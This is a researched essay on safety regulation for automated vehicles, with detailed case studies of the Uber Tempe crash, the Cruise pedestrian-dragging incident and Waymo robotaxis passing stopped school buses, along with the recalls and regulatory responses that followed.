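Even "as good as a careful driver" needs a measure of good driving. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that accident statistics, rule violations or changes in traffic flow could each be that measure. A car might do better on one measure and worse on another, for example by having fewer crashes but holding up traffic.

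The regulation partly addresses the objection that a human is the wrong standard for a machine that never gets distracted. Its formula uses a reaction time of 0.35 seconds, less than half the careful driver's 0.75-second delay, and under its guidance automated cars are expected to prevent some collisions that are unpreventable by human standards. But it offers both driver models as guidance without specifying which one prevails when their results differ, so a manufacturer and an approval authority could reach opposite conclusions about the same cut-in.

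The regulation prohibits preventable collisions in one sentence, which a 21-page annex, mostly diagrams and charts, helps to interpret. Even with the annex, the rule falls well short of a full performance specification. The annex's models cover only cut-ins, sudden braking and vehicles that swerve away, and their purpose is to classify collisions. A manufacturer can build a car that steers round a danger instead of braking, or that keeps far enough back that it seldom meets one.

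### From one manoeuvre to all driving

Mattas and colleagues describe four ways to regulate automated driving. A regulator can set an overall target, such as a maximum number of deaths, and leave the developer to prove that the system meets it. It can test the system in a fixed set of scenarios, weighted by how often they occur. It can define which situations the system must survive, or it can prescribe how the system drives. Regulation 157 mainly defines situations, but it also prescribes some behaviour, such as the following distance. This makes approval transparent, but passing gives little indication of how many accidents the system would prevent on real roads. Badly chosen requirements may also force engineers into a worse design. Mattas and colleagues thought this risk acceptable for a system with such a narrow use, and expected the risk to grow with the system's complexity.

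The UN's wider regulation on automated driving systems, adopted on 24 June 2026, covers fully autonomous vehicles, including robotaxis. It relies more on evidence from the manufacturer. As WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports, the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver and comply with traffic rules. The manufacturer must:

- run an audited safety management system for the product's whole life;
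- show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, using simulation, track tests and trials on real roads;
- prove that its test methods, including simulations, are credible;
- monitor the vehicles in service and report on their performance;
- fit a device that records safety-relevant data.

A safety case is the argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe. It can cover hazards missing from a list of test scenarios, but its quality depends on the manufacturer's honesty and the auditor's skill. The European Union had already combined safety cases with testing in its rules for fully automated vehicles. According to the text on EUR-Lex, such systems are too complex to assess through performance requirements and tests alone, so manufacturers must also document that their systems are free of unreasonable safety risks.

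The wider regulation is unlikely to be in force before the end of 2026. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party behind it, expected it to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. WAM reported that it would take effect in only about a month. January is more plausible under the agreement that also covers Regulation 157, since that regulation took the same seven months to take effect after its adoption in June 2020.

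Countries adopted identical rules under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which doesn't include this mutual recognition, so their national rules matter more to a manufacturer that wants to sell there.

China is preparing its own mandatory standards. They will build on the global regulation with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). They will cover Level 3 systems, which need a driver ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need one within their operational design domain. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the drafting was complete by June 2026 and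 the standard was awaiting approval.

The Chinese standard sets minimum safety levels for each degree of automation and introduces standardised test scenarios. It also strengthens requirements to train and inform users, so that they don't misuse or overtrust the system. The global regulation supplies the framework for safety management, documentation and monitoring after sale. Neither Xinhua nor 王 mentions specific forbidden manoeuvres, so the announced additions lean towards performance tests rather than prohibitions.

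Standardised scenarios let an authority compare manufacturers fairly, but a manufacturer that knows the scenarios can tune its software to pass them. Mattas and colleagues describe a proposal to address this by letting authorities test Regulation 157 systems in any scenario. An authority would then need a driver model to determine in which unfamiliar scenarios a system should be able to avoid a collision.

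## When the safe response fails: the Tempe and San Francisco crashes

The monitors, formal models and regulation described so far are all based on the assumption that the fallback response makes everyone safer. Koopman and Wagner considered that response the easier part of the problem, but two crashes cast doubt on the assumption. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit a pedestrian, but its design prevented it from braking. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi ran over a pedestrian and then pulled over with her underneath it.

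### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of detection

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing its driving software on a modified Volvo XC90, with an operator behind the wheel. On the evening of 18 March, the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across the road in front of it, where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software had interpreted the pedestrian. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the following timeline.

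| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
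| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The car detected the woman early enough to stop, since it could have stopped from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. But the software predicted an object's path from its classification. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, it ignored the object's earlier positions. The woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but after each change the software treated her as a new object that had never moved.

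Uber's software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it could not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because the design allowed that goal only near a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path from her speed, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. The Munich checker allows for any movement it has no rule against. Uber's software instead started with a list of things road users normally do, which did not include crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people doing this.

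At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer round the pedestrian to the right. Three-tenths of a second later, she was too far across for that to work, and the software detected an emergency.

### The second in which the car waited

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s² or with a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.

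If the car could then still avoid the collision within its limits, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If it couldn't, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

These rules left little room for emergency braking. If an obstacle stays still, the car must brake harder after the one-second wait than before it, so a collision it couldn't avoid within its limits at the start is still unavoidable at the end. The car would therefore slow only gradually for a person standing still in the road. It could brake hard after the wait only if the obstacle moved or the software had initially misjudged the danger.

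In Tempe, the car was roughly 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency, based on its recorded speeds. It covered about 19 of those metres during the one-second suppression period, which ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The table roughly estimates what braking as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have achieved, ignoring any delay in the brakes and the gentle slowing already under way for a turn.

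| Response with 1.2 seconds left | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Braking within Uber's limits (7 m/s², 5 m/s³) | About 35 mph |
| The same, with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph |
| Full braking at once (0.92 g, from police tests at the site) | Stops just short |

Removing the one-second wait would have made little difference by itself, because the jerk limit would have kept the car from braking hard in time. If the car had braked fully, with a 0.2-second delay before the brakes took effect, it would have hit the woman at about 14 mph. But any of these responses would also have given her slightly longer to walk clear.

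According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber used the suppression because it was concerned that its unfinished software would detect hazards that didn't exist and make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily.

A hypothetical example shows why this is a serious problem. Suppose the software checks for emergencies ten times a second and is wrong once in a million checks. Each car then has a false emergency about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving ten hours a day, has about 36 a day, while real emergencies like the one in Tempe might be years apart. Almost every hard stop would be a mistake. If most false detections disappear within a second, waiting that long before braking prevents most of these stops and makes test drives much smoother, but the delay is dangerous in the rare case when the hazard is real.

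A shorter wait might have removed many of the same errors. At ten checks a second, requiring three detections in a row would take 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 43 mph travels about 4 metres instead of 19. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in unfinished software. It objected to combining the suppression with a rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable, because that left the operator as the only protection.

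Uber's car gave its operator no signal when the suppression began, so she didn't know that her one second to respond had started. Under UN Regulation 157, a car normally waits at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over. The operator's phone was streaming a video, and she had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

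The NTSB named the safety operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It also cited consistent research findings that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

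### The brakes Uber had switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with its own checker, an emergency braking system that used a separate radar and camera to detect vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and braked if a collision was imminent. Uber's car switched this system off whenever the company's software was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that both sets of radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

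After the crash, Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and crossing angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the 20 variations, the car slowed enough for the pedestrian to get past. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo's system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so much of its advantage came from braking hard as soon as it detected the danger. It couldn't plan a route or change lanes, but it was better at emergency braking than Uber's far more complex software.

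The simulation favoured Volvo, which was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. But independent tests support the general result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly. Volvo's braking system would very probably have made the impact less severe, but it is less certain that the system would have prevented the crash.

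Uber tried shortening the suppression period, then removed it before resuming testing in December 2018. The car now braked hard even when braking could only reduce the force of an impact, and Uber had raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. The software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber had previously disabled Volvo's emergency braking, an independent check, because it conflicted with Uber's own system. Resolving the conflict took less than nine months. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system took priority, so Volvo's braking now stayed on.

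Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Braking from 25 mph takes less than a third of the distance it takes from 45 mph, so fewer situations require emergency braking. The result therefore doesn't show how often the car would have braked unnecessarily at the speeds it used in Tempe.

### San Francisco: pulling over with a person under the car

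In San Francisco, the danger came from what the car did after it had braked hard and stopped. Cruise (2024) filed reports of two investigations with California's utilities regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed what the car had done.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. She landed 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her. The taxi began braking 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

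Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the pedestrian. People typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking would have taken more than another second. The Nissan had hit her only 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. The software could have reacted faster, but it made no allowance for a collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian, and the taxi sped up slightly after that collision. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her if it had requested full braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which would have given the software about two seconds to respond after the Nissan hit her. In its summary, Exponent writes more cautiously that the second collision might have been unavoidable even then.

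The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

The car did this because its software chose the wrong fallback response. After a collision, the software estimated what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it was. It was meant to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, and an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moved out of traffic before parking, after a less severe collision at the side.

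As a precaution, the software treated anything the car hit as a person unless it was a vehicle or large object, but it got the location of the impact wrong. Just before the collision, the woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore located her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

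Even the wrong response did not require the taxi to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the lane's edge was in the wrong place on the stored map, so the software looked for a stopping place further on. Exponent identifies the wrong impact location as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. If either the impact location or the map had been correct, the taxi would probably not have moved.

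A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's motion, which first triggered the traction control. Then one rear wheel's rotation differed from the others', and the software treated the difference as a fault and ordered an immediate stop. No part of the system had recognised that a person was under the car. The dragging ended because of a check on the wheels, similar to the comparison of speed measurements on Carnegie Mellon's unmanned ground vehicle.

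Cruise had remote staff who monitored accidents, but the taxi pulled over without waiting for them. According to an interviewer's notes that Quinn Emanuel quotes, one remote worker saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Exponent writes that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met its main regulators the next day. In those meetings, Cruise relied on a video to show the dragging and didn't mention it aloud, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead them, though it interviewed only Cruise's side. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. Regulators need to know about events like the dragging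 to judge a fallback response.

### A new prohibition

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the pullover as a manoeuvre intended to minimise safety risks and disruption after a collision. The defective software could choose to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was, particularly after hitting someone low on the ground in front of it. The recall covered all 950 copies of the driverless software. Cruise fixed the defect by updating its collision-detection software, and stated that with the update the car "would have remained stationary".

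The filing doesn't include the new logic, but in effect the update prohibited the car from moving after this kind of collision. That rule is much simpler than the behaviour it replaced. To follow it, the car only has to detect that it has hit something that might be a person. Pulling over safely also requires it to determine what it hit, where that person is now, where the lane ends and whether the way there is clear.

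The forbidden-behaviour rule "Don't move if you detect a person under the car" would have failed in San Francisco because the sensors had lost sight of the pedestrian. An envelope rule, "Don't move until you have established that nobody is under the car", would have kept the taxi still because it could not have established this without seeing her. The envelope will sometimes leave a car blocking a lane after a harmless scrape, but a remote worker with access to the side camera could often resolve that within a minute or so.

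The drawback of a rule against moving after any contact may be fairly small. Uber's test fleet recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in about 18 months before the Tempe crash, so the rule would have applied about twice a month across the fleet. The drawback is greater on a motorway, where another vehicle may hit a car that stays stopped in its lane.

Cruise estimated that its old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had driven only about five million miles, so road testing alone would probably not have revealed the fault. At the estimated rate, a fleet covering the 271 million miles that Waymo has driven would have between 3 and 27 such collisions. Koopman warned about rare surprises like this one, which occurred in the part of the system meant to handle surprises.

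### Where to stop, and for how long

Cruise had a separate scale of responses for faults in the car. With a minor fault, the car finished its shift or its current trip. With a more serious one, it pulled over at the roadside. If its ability to drive was worse still, it slowed gradually while steering out of places such as junctions. If it had lost its main driving functions altogether, it stopped quickly in its lane.

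The scale reasonably makes stopping in the lane a last resort. A car that stops in a junction blocks traffic from several directions, and one that stops in fast traffic may cause a rear-end collision. But the scale ranks responses by how well the car can still drive. After the San Francisco collision, the taxi was fully able to drive, yet the right response was to stop in its lane, which Cruise had reserved for its most badly damaged cars.

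A fallback response therefore needs its own limits. Before the car moves, it must confirm that nobody is under it or touching it, that its destination is permitted and that the path there is clear. If the wheels meet unexpected resistance while it is moving, it should stop at once. The taxi's wheel-speed fault came about two seconds after the traction-control event, and the taxi took another three seconds to stop. Koopman and colleagues' patented design checks its prepared stop against a map, but even it could miss a person under the bumper whom the sensors no longer detect.

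Somebody also has to collect the stopped car. In the three most serious states on Cruise's scale, the car parked with its hazard lights on and waited for a field team to retrieve it. One stopped car is a nuisance, but a bad map or software fault that affected a whole fleet could stop many cars in the same part of a city at once, and the field teams would have to reach them through the traffic those cars were blocking.

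### Braking for nothing

Uber's engineers were right that unnecessary braking can hurt people. Suppose a driver is following 20 metres, or one second, behind a robotaxi at 72 km/h. The taxi brakes at 7 m/s² because of a false alarm. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, she hits the taxi at a closing speed of about 38 km/h.

But if the taxi brakes for only one second, finds that the alarm was false and releases the brakes, the driver behind can slow down with more than 9 metres to spare. So the car could do better than Uber's, which waited a second before deciding whether to brake. It could brake immediately and use that second to decide whether to keep braking. Passengers would feel the braking at every false alarm, and a driver following much more closely might still hit the car. In Tempe, though, the car would have been braking throughout the last 1.2 seconds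 before impact.

Of the 37 crashes and incidents recorded for Uber's automated test cars before the Tempe crash, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle struck the test car. The NTSB doesn't attribute these collisions to unnecessary braking, and some may have happened while the test car was waiting at a light. Even so, they gave a developer reason to worry about the driver behind.

Cruise's next recall dealt with unnecessary braking. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), submitted in August of that year, covers 1,194 units running software from before the company resumed supervised driving in May. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* warns that unexpected braking may increase the risk of a rear-end collision with a road user following closely. In some cases, the car braked because its software had misjudged a danger ahead. In others, it braked because the close follower had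 made its sensors less precise.

Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the driver behind is to blame for a rear-end collision. A checker that can trigger hard braking must still account for the distance to the vehicle behind, because the harm a false alarm can do depends on it.

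## One explicit prohibition in service: Waymo and stopped school buses

Cruise's engineers wrote their rule against moving after a collision only after a taxi had dragged someone down the street, but the rule against passing stopped school buses existed before robotaxis broke it. When an American school bus stops for children to get on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and other drivers must stop and wait until the signals end. School districts in Austin and Atlanta have nevertheless recorded Waymo's robotaxis passing stopped buses about 30 times since the summer of 2025, some of them after the company had changed its software to prevent it.

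The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened its investigation after a media report from Atlanta. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered round the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front and drove away down the other side. It passed close to students who were getting off. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

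School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* explains that cameras on all 519 of the Austin school district's buses record passing vehicles. A contractor filters the recordings, and district police decide which ones show a violation. By mid-January 2026, they had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports six more from Atlanta's public schools. Children were visible in seven of the first 22 Austin recordings, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. In one case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was still crossing the road.

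### Stopping and staying stopped

A car can leave a stop sign when the way is clear, but it has to stay stopped for a school bus until the signals stop, even if nothing is moving. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the Austin district's transport, told School Transportation News that Waymo's cars treated the bus like a stop sign, and that some didn't stop at all. A car that stops but sets off too soon has probably recognised the bus and made the wrong decision, while one that never stops may have missed the signals.

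The software has to track a school bus's signals over time, because a flashing lamp is dark for part of every cycle and a single camera frame can show the lights apparently off. Lights also differ between makes of bus, and low sun can wash them out. The stop arm is on the driver's side. The car in Atlanta came from the other side, with the bus between it and the arm, so it would have had to rely on the lights and the crossing arm, a bar at the front that keeps children from walking too close to the bumper.

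Whether the rule applies also depends on the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a bus that stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin. A Waymo car was coming the other way, with a turning lane and another traffic lane between them. Texas law required the car to stop, but would not have if a physical barrier had separated the two directions of traffic. The software therefore needs a map that records barriers and a way to determine which state's law applies.

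The signals may also start when the car is already close. The speed limit on East Oltorf Street is 35 mph (56 km/h). From that speed, a car that responds in half a second needs 38 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and 23 metres if it brakes at 8. If the arm starts to move when the car is 15 metres away, the car will end up beside the bus or past it. To obey the rule reliably, the car has to slow down before the rule applies. If it slows to 20 mph (32 km/h) whenever it sees a school bus pulling up, it can stop in less than 15 metres, even at the lower braking rate.

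A car that has come alongside the bus then has to stop there or drive on. Stopping seems the better default unless the car has already cleared the space in front of the bus, where a child may step out from behind the bonnet. A stopped car may block the children's way, but it won't run into them.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) defines the behaviour under investigation to include passing an extended stop arm and passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload passengers, doing so, or finishing. The agency asked Waymo what criteria the software or a remote worker used to decide that a car could proceed despite a stopped bus, and whether the approach varied from place to place.

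### Two rules in the wrong order

Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA that December. The cars were supposed to stay stopped for a bus with its signals on, and also to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public and school buses. While a car was waiting, its software sometimes classified the car as holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

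The feature for keeping the cars out of the way had existed for some time without causing these violations. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and the software began classifying the cars as in the way. Jackson and colleagues had warned that every change to the code undermines the evidence of past safety, and this change led cars to break a rule about school buses.

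A rulebook would have settled the conflict by ranking the two rules. Waymo's remedy does much the same, since the software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. With most buses this causes no problem, because a bus that is loading children isn't about to move. An ambulance coming up behind the waiting car would be a harder case.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating why more cars were passing buses. Waymo installed the update across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, its Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and decided on a recall anyway. The recall was a formal report of a defect in 3,067 copies of the software, all of which Waymo had already updated.

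Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, and reported no collisions. The Austin district had counted 20 violations by the time of the filing. The fault may not explain the others, or Waymo may not have known about them yet.

### Violations after the fix

On 20 November, the district's lawyer wrote that five more violations had occurred since 5 November, when Waymo told the district that the updates were in place. These don't prove that the fix failed, because some cars ran the old software until 17 November. Later violations are stronger evidence that it failed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, and the NTSB lists another incident on 14 January. On 19 December, a car slowed but didn't stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it.

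In early December, the district had lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo had brought two cars for four hours of tests. The company said it was collecting data on light patterns and conditions, which suggests that recognising the signals was still part of the problem.

The incident on East Oltorf Street on 12 January had a different cause. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Three human drivers had already passed the bus, and a fourth did so before the worker answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed it.

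In this case, the car behaved correctly until a person gave it the wrong instruction. A separate checker with this one rule might have prevented the violation, but only if it could recognise the signals better than the driving software, whose uncertainty triggered the request for human help. Waymo could instead have the car wait until it detects with confidence that the signals are off, which would usually delay it by about a minute. A bus that had broken down with its lights flashing could block the car indefinitely, so someone would still need to be able to authorise it to move.

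On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall's remedy worked. Reuters reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet determined whether the fix was adequate or what caused the later incidents.

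The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The fault affected most of the fleet for only about two months, while the period since then includes about nine months of school. If nearly as many incidents came before the fix as after, the monthly rate would have fallen by more than three-quarters. But if the incidents stopped in March along with the citations, the later ones all happened within about four months, and the rate in those months would have been only about half lower. The public can't settle this because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

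### When the breach is part of the design

Waymo hadn't intended its cars to pass stopped school buses, but Tesla had deliberately programmed the software it recalled in 2022 to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), although the law requires a full stop. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, use the Tesla case to show what current definitions of safety leave out.

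ISO 26262 defines a malfunction as a failure or behaviour the designers didn't intend. A rolling stop that the designers intended is therefore not a malfunction, and it would pass a test against the design. Koopman and Widen point out an implicit assumption in the standard that a system is safe if it carries out its design perfectly. ISO 21448 does cover inadequate designs.

Waymo had to find out why its cars were breaking a rule they were supposed to follow, whereas Tesla could comply by removing a feature. The violations continued after Waymo removed the first cause.

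### Crash rates against constraints

Waymo has defended itself with its crash record. It told FOX 7 Austin that its cars have "12x fewer" crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers (a reduction of about 92%). According to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, the company claims a 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries, compared with its 82% for all injury crashes. The insurers' study independently supports the general result, but not the figures for pedestrians or serious injuries. All such comparisons need a group of human drivers on similar roads, which Koopman and Widen consider difficult to establish.

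Average risk matters most in deciding whether to take the cars off the road. The Austin district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports. If Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes holds at those hours and people drove the same trips instead, those trips would have more than five times as many injury crashes, and some of the victims would be children. The human drivers would also pass stopped school buses, as five did on East Oltorf Street. According to Waymo's recall filing, the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working while its cars drove past the buses, so breaking the rule didn't disable the cars' other protections.

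But an average over all driving can hide a serious danger in a rare situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 of human drivers' injury crashes happens near a stopped school bus, and that a robotaxi is 100 times as dangerous as a human driver there. Its overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 81%. Some harms don't appear in crash figures. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that none definitively hurt anyone, but delaying a fire engine still adds to the risk for the people waiting for it.

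Koopman and Widen want definitions of safety to include legal and ethical constraints as well as the chance and severity of harm. In a 2025 interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, Koopman describes safety as a set of constraints that a vehicle must meet separately, covering overall risk, the shifting of risk onto vulnerable people, negligent driving, specific dangerous behaviours, and ethics and equity. The vehicle's maker may optimise anything else only once the vehicle meets all of them. A low crash rate doesn't excuse a vehicle for passing stopped school buses, just as it wouldn't excuse a person: "We do not let crash-free human drivers break traffic laws".

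One objection to treating each constraint as a veto is that a single failing could keep a vehicle off the road even though it would prevent many injuries. People don't meet every constraint either, and Koopman and Widen accept that human drivers make all the kinds of mistake they describe. But Koopman asks for "acceptably low rates" of negligent and dangerous driving, so one violation in a million encounters with buses might satisfy him. The dispute is then partly about what rate is acceptable and who decides.

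Nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can work out from the published figures how often Waymo's cars commit a violation when they encounter a stopped school bus. The Austin district's police have issued more than 7,000 violations to all drivers. If that covers the same period as Waymo's 24, Waymo accounts for about one in 300. Whether its cars did better or worse than average depends on whether they made up more or less than one in 300 of the vehicles that encountered a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars had encountered one.

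Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, said that about 98% of the people cited once in the autumn term weren't cited again, while Waymo kept receiving citations. The comparison is partly unfair to Waymo, because a fleet meets far more buses than any single driver does. But the same software drives every car, so Waymo can correct all of them after the first violation, which nobody can do with 7,000 separate people.

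Waymo's crash rates are a good reason not to ban its cars altogether, but a poor reason to tolerate this behaviour. NHTSA likewise looks for specific defects and, as Koopman and Widen note, has not traditionally weighed them against a vehicle's overall effect on safety. Waymo acted consistently with that approach when it recalled the software despite its crash record, but it refused to stop driving during school hours, which relied on the recent fixes being good enough.

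### Penalties without a driver

Austin's school district could cite Waymo because it mails citations to a vehicle's registered owner. Bot Mutiny reports that the tickets were $300 each, so 24 would come to $7,200. Waymo could have faced a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for failing to answer NHTSA's letter. The ticket fines do little to deter a company with thousands of cars, but the tickets did supply evidence for the recall.

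In California, police could ticket only a licensed driver for a moving violation, so officers in San Bruno had nobody to ticket when they stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in 2025. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of AV noncompliance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then reviews the incident. If the manufacturer can't correct the problem, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, Jacobs writes in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*. The DMV can also limit where and how fast the cars drive.

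This threatens a company that depends on its permit much more than a fine does. But in CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, state senator Dave Cortese said the rules might not change companies' behaviour much in the short term. He has proposed limiting how many cars each remote worker can monitor, and wants those workers to understand California's traffic laws. The mistaken answer from Michigan about a bus in Texas suggests this matters.

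Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that on 11 November 2026 the DMV used its power over permits to ban Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three Waymo cars had driven into a freeway construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard" from repeated incursions into construction zones, not a series of police notices, so the ban is not evidence that the notices work. It lasts until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem.

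Waymo responded by suspending commercial freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including in Texas, Arizona and Florida. It was therefore willing to narrow its operational design domain, at least once a regulator had acted. The suspension still let the cars drive on city streets. School buses stop on those streets, so the closest equivalent restriction for school buses would be the ban that Austin asked for, which would take the cars off every street for more than eight hours of each school day.

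## Rule-based checks around learned driving models

Waymo's rule about school buses is easy to state, but the software it applies to is largely learned. Developers used to write separate programs to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. Increasingly, they train one large neural network to turn sensor data into a path. In a pure "end-to-end" system, everything the network computes between the sensor data and the path is a set of numbers whose meanings nobody chose. Applying a rule about stopped buses requires something in the software that represents a bus, and engineers can't easily find that in such a network.

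Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building such systems. Waymo has tried the same tools, and its executive Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that "just pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar". This claim rests on Waymo's own evidence, and the company has a commercial interest in it.

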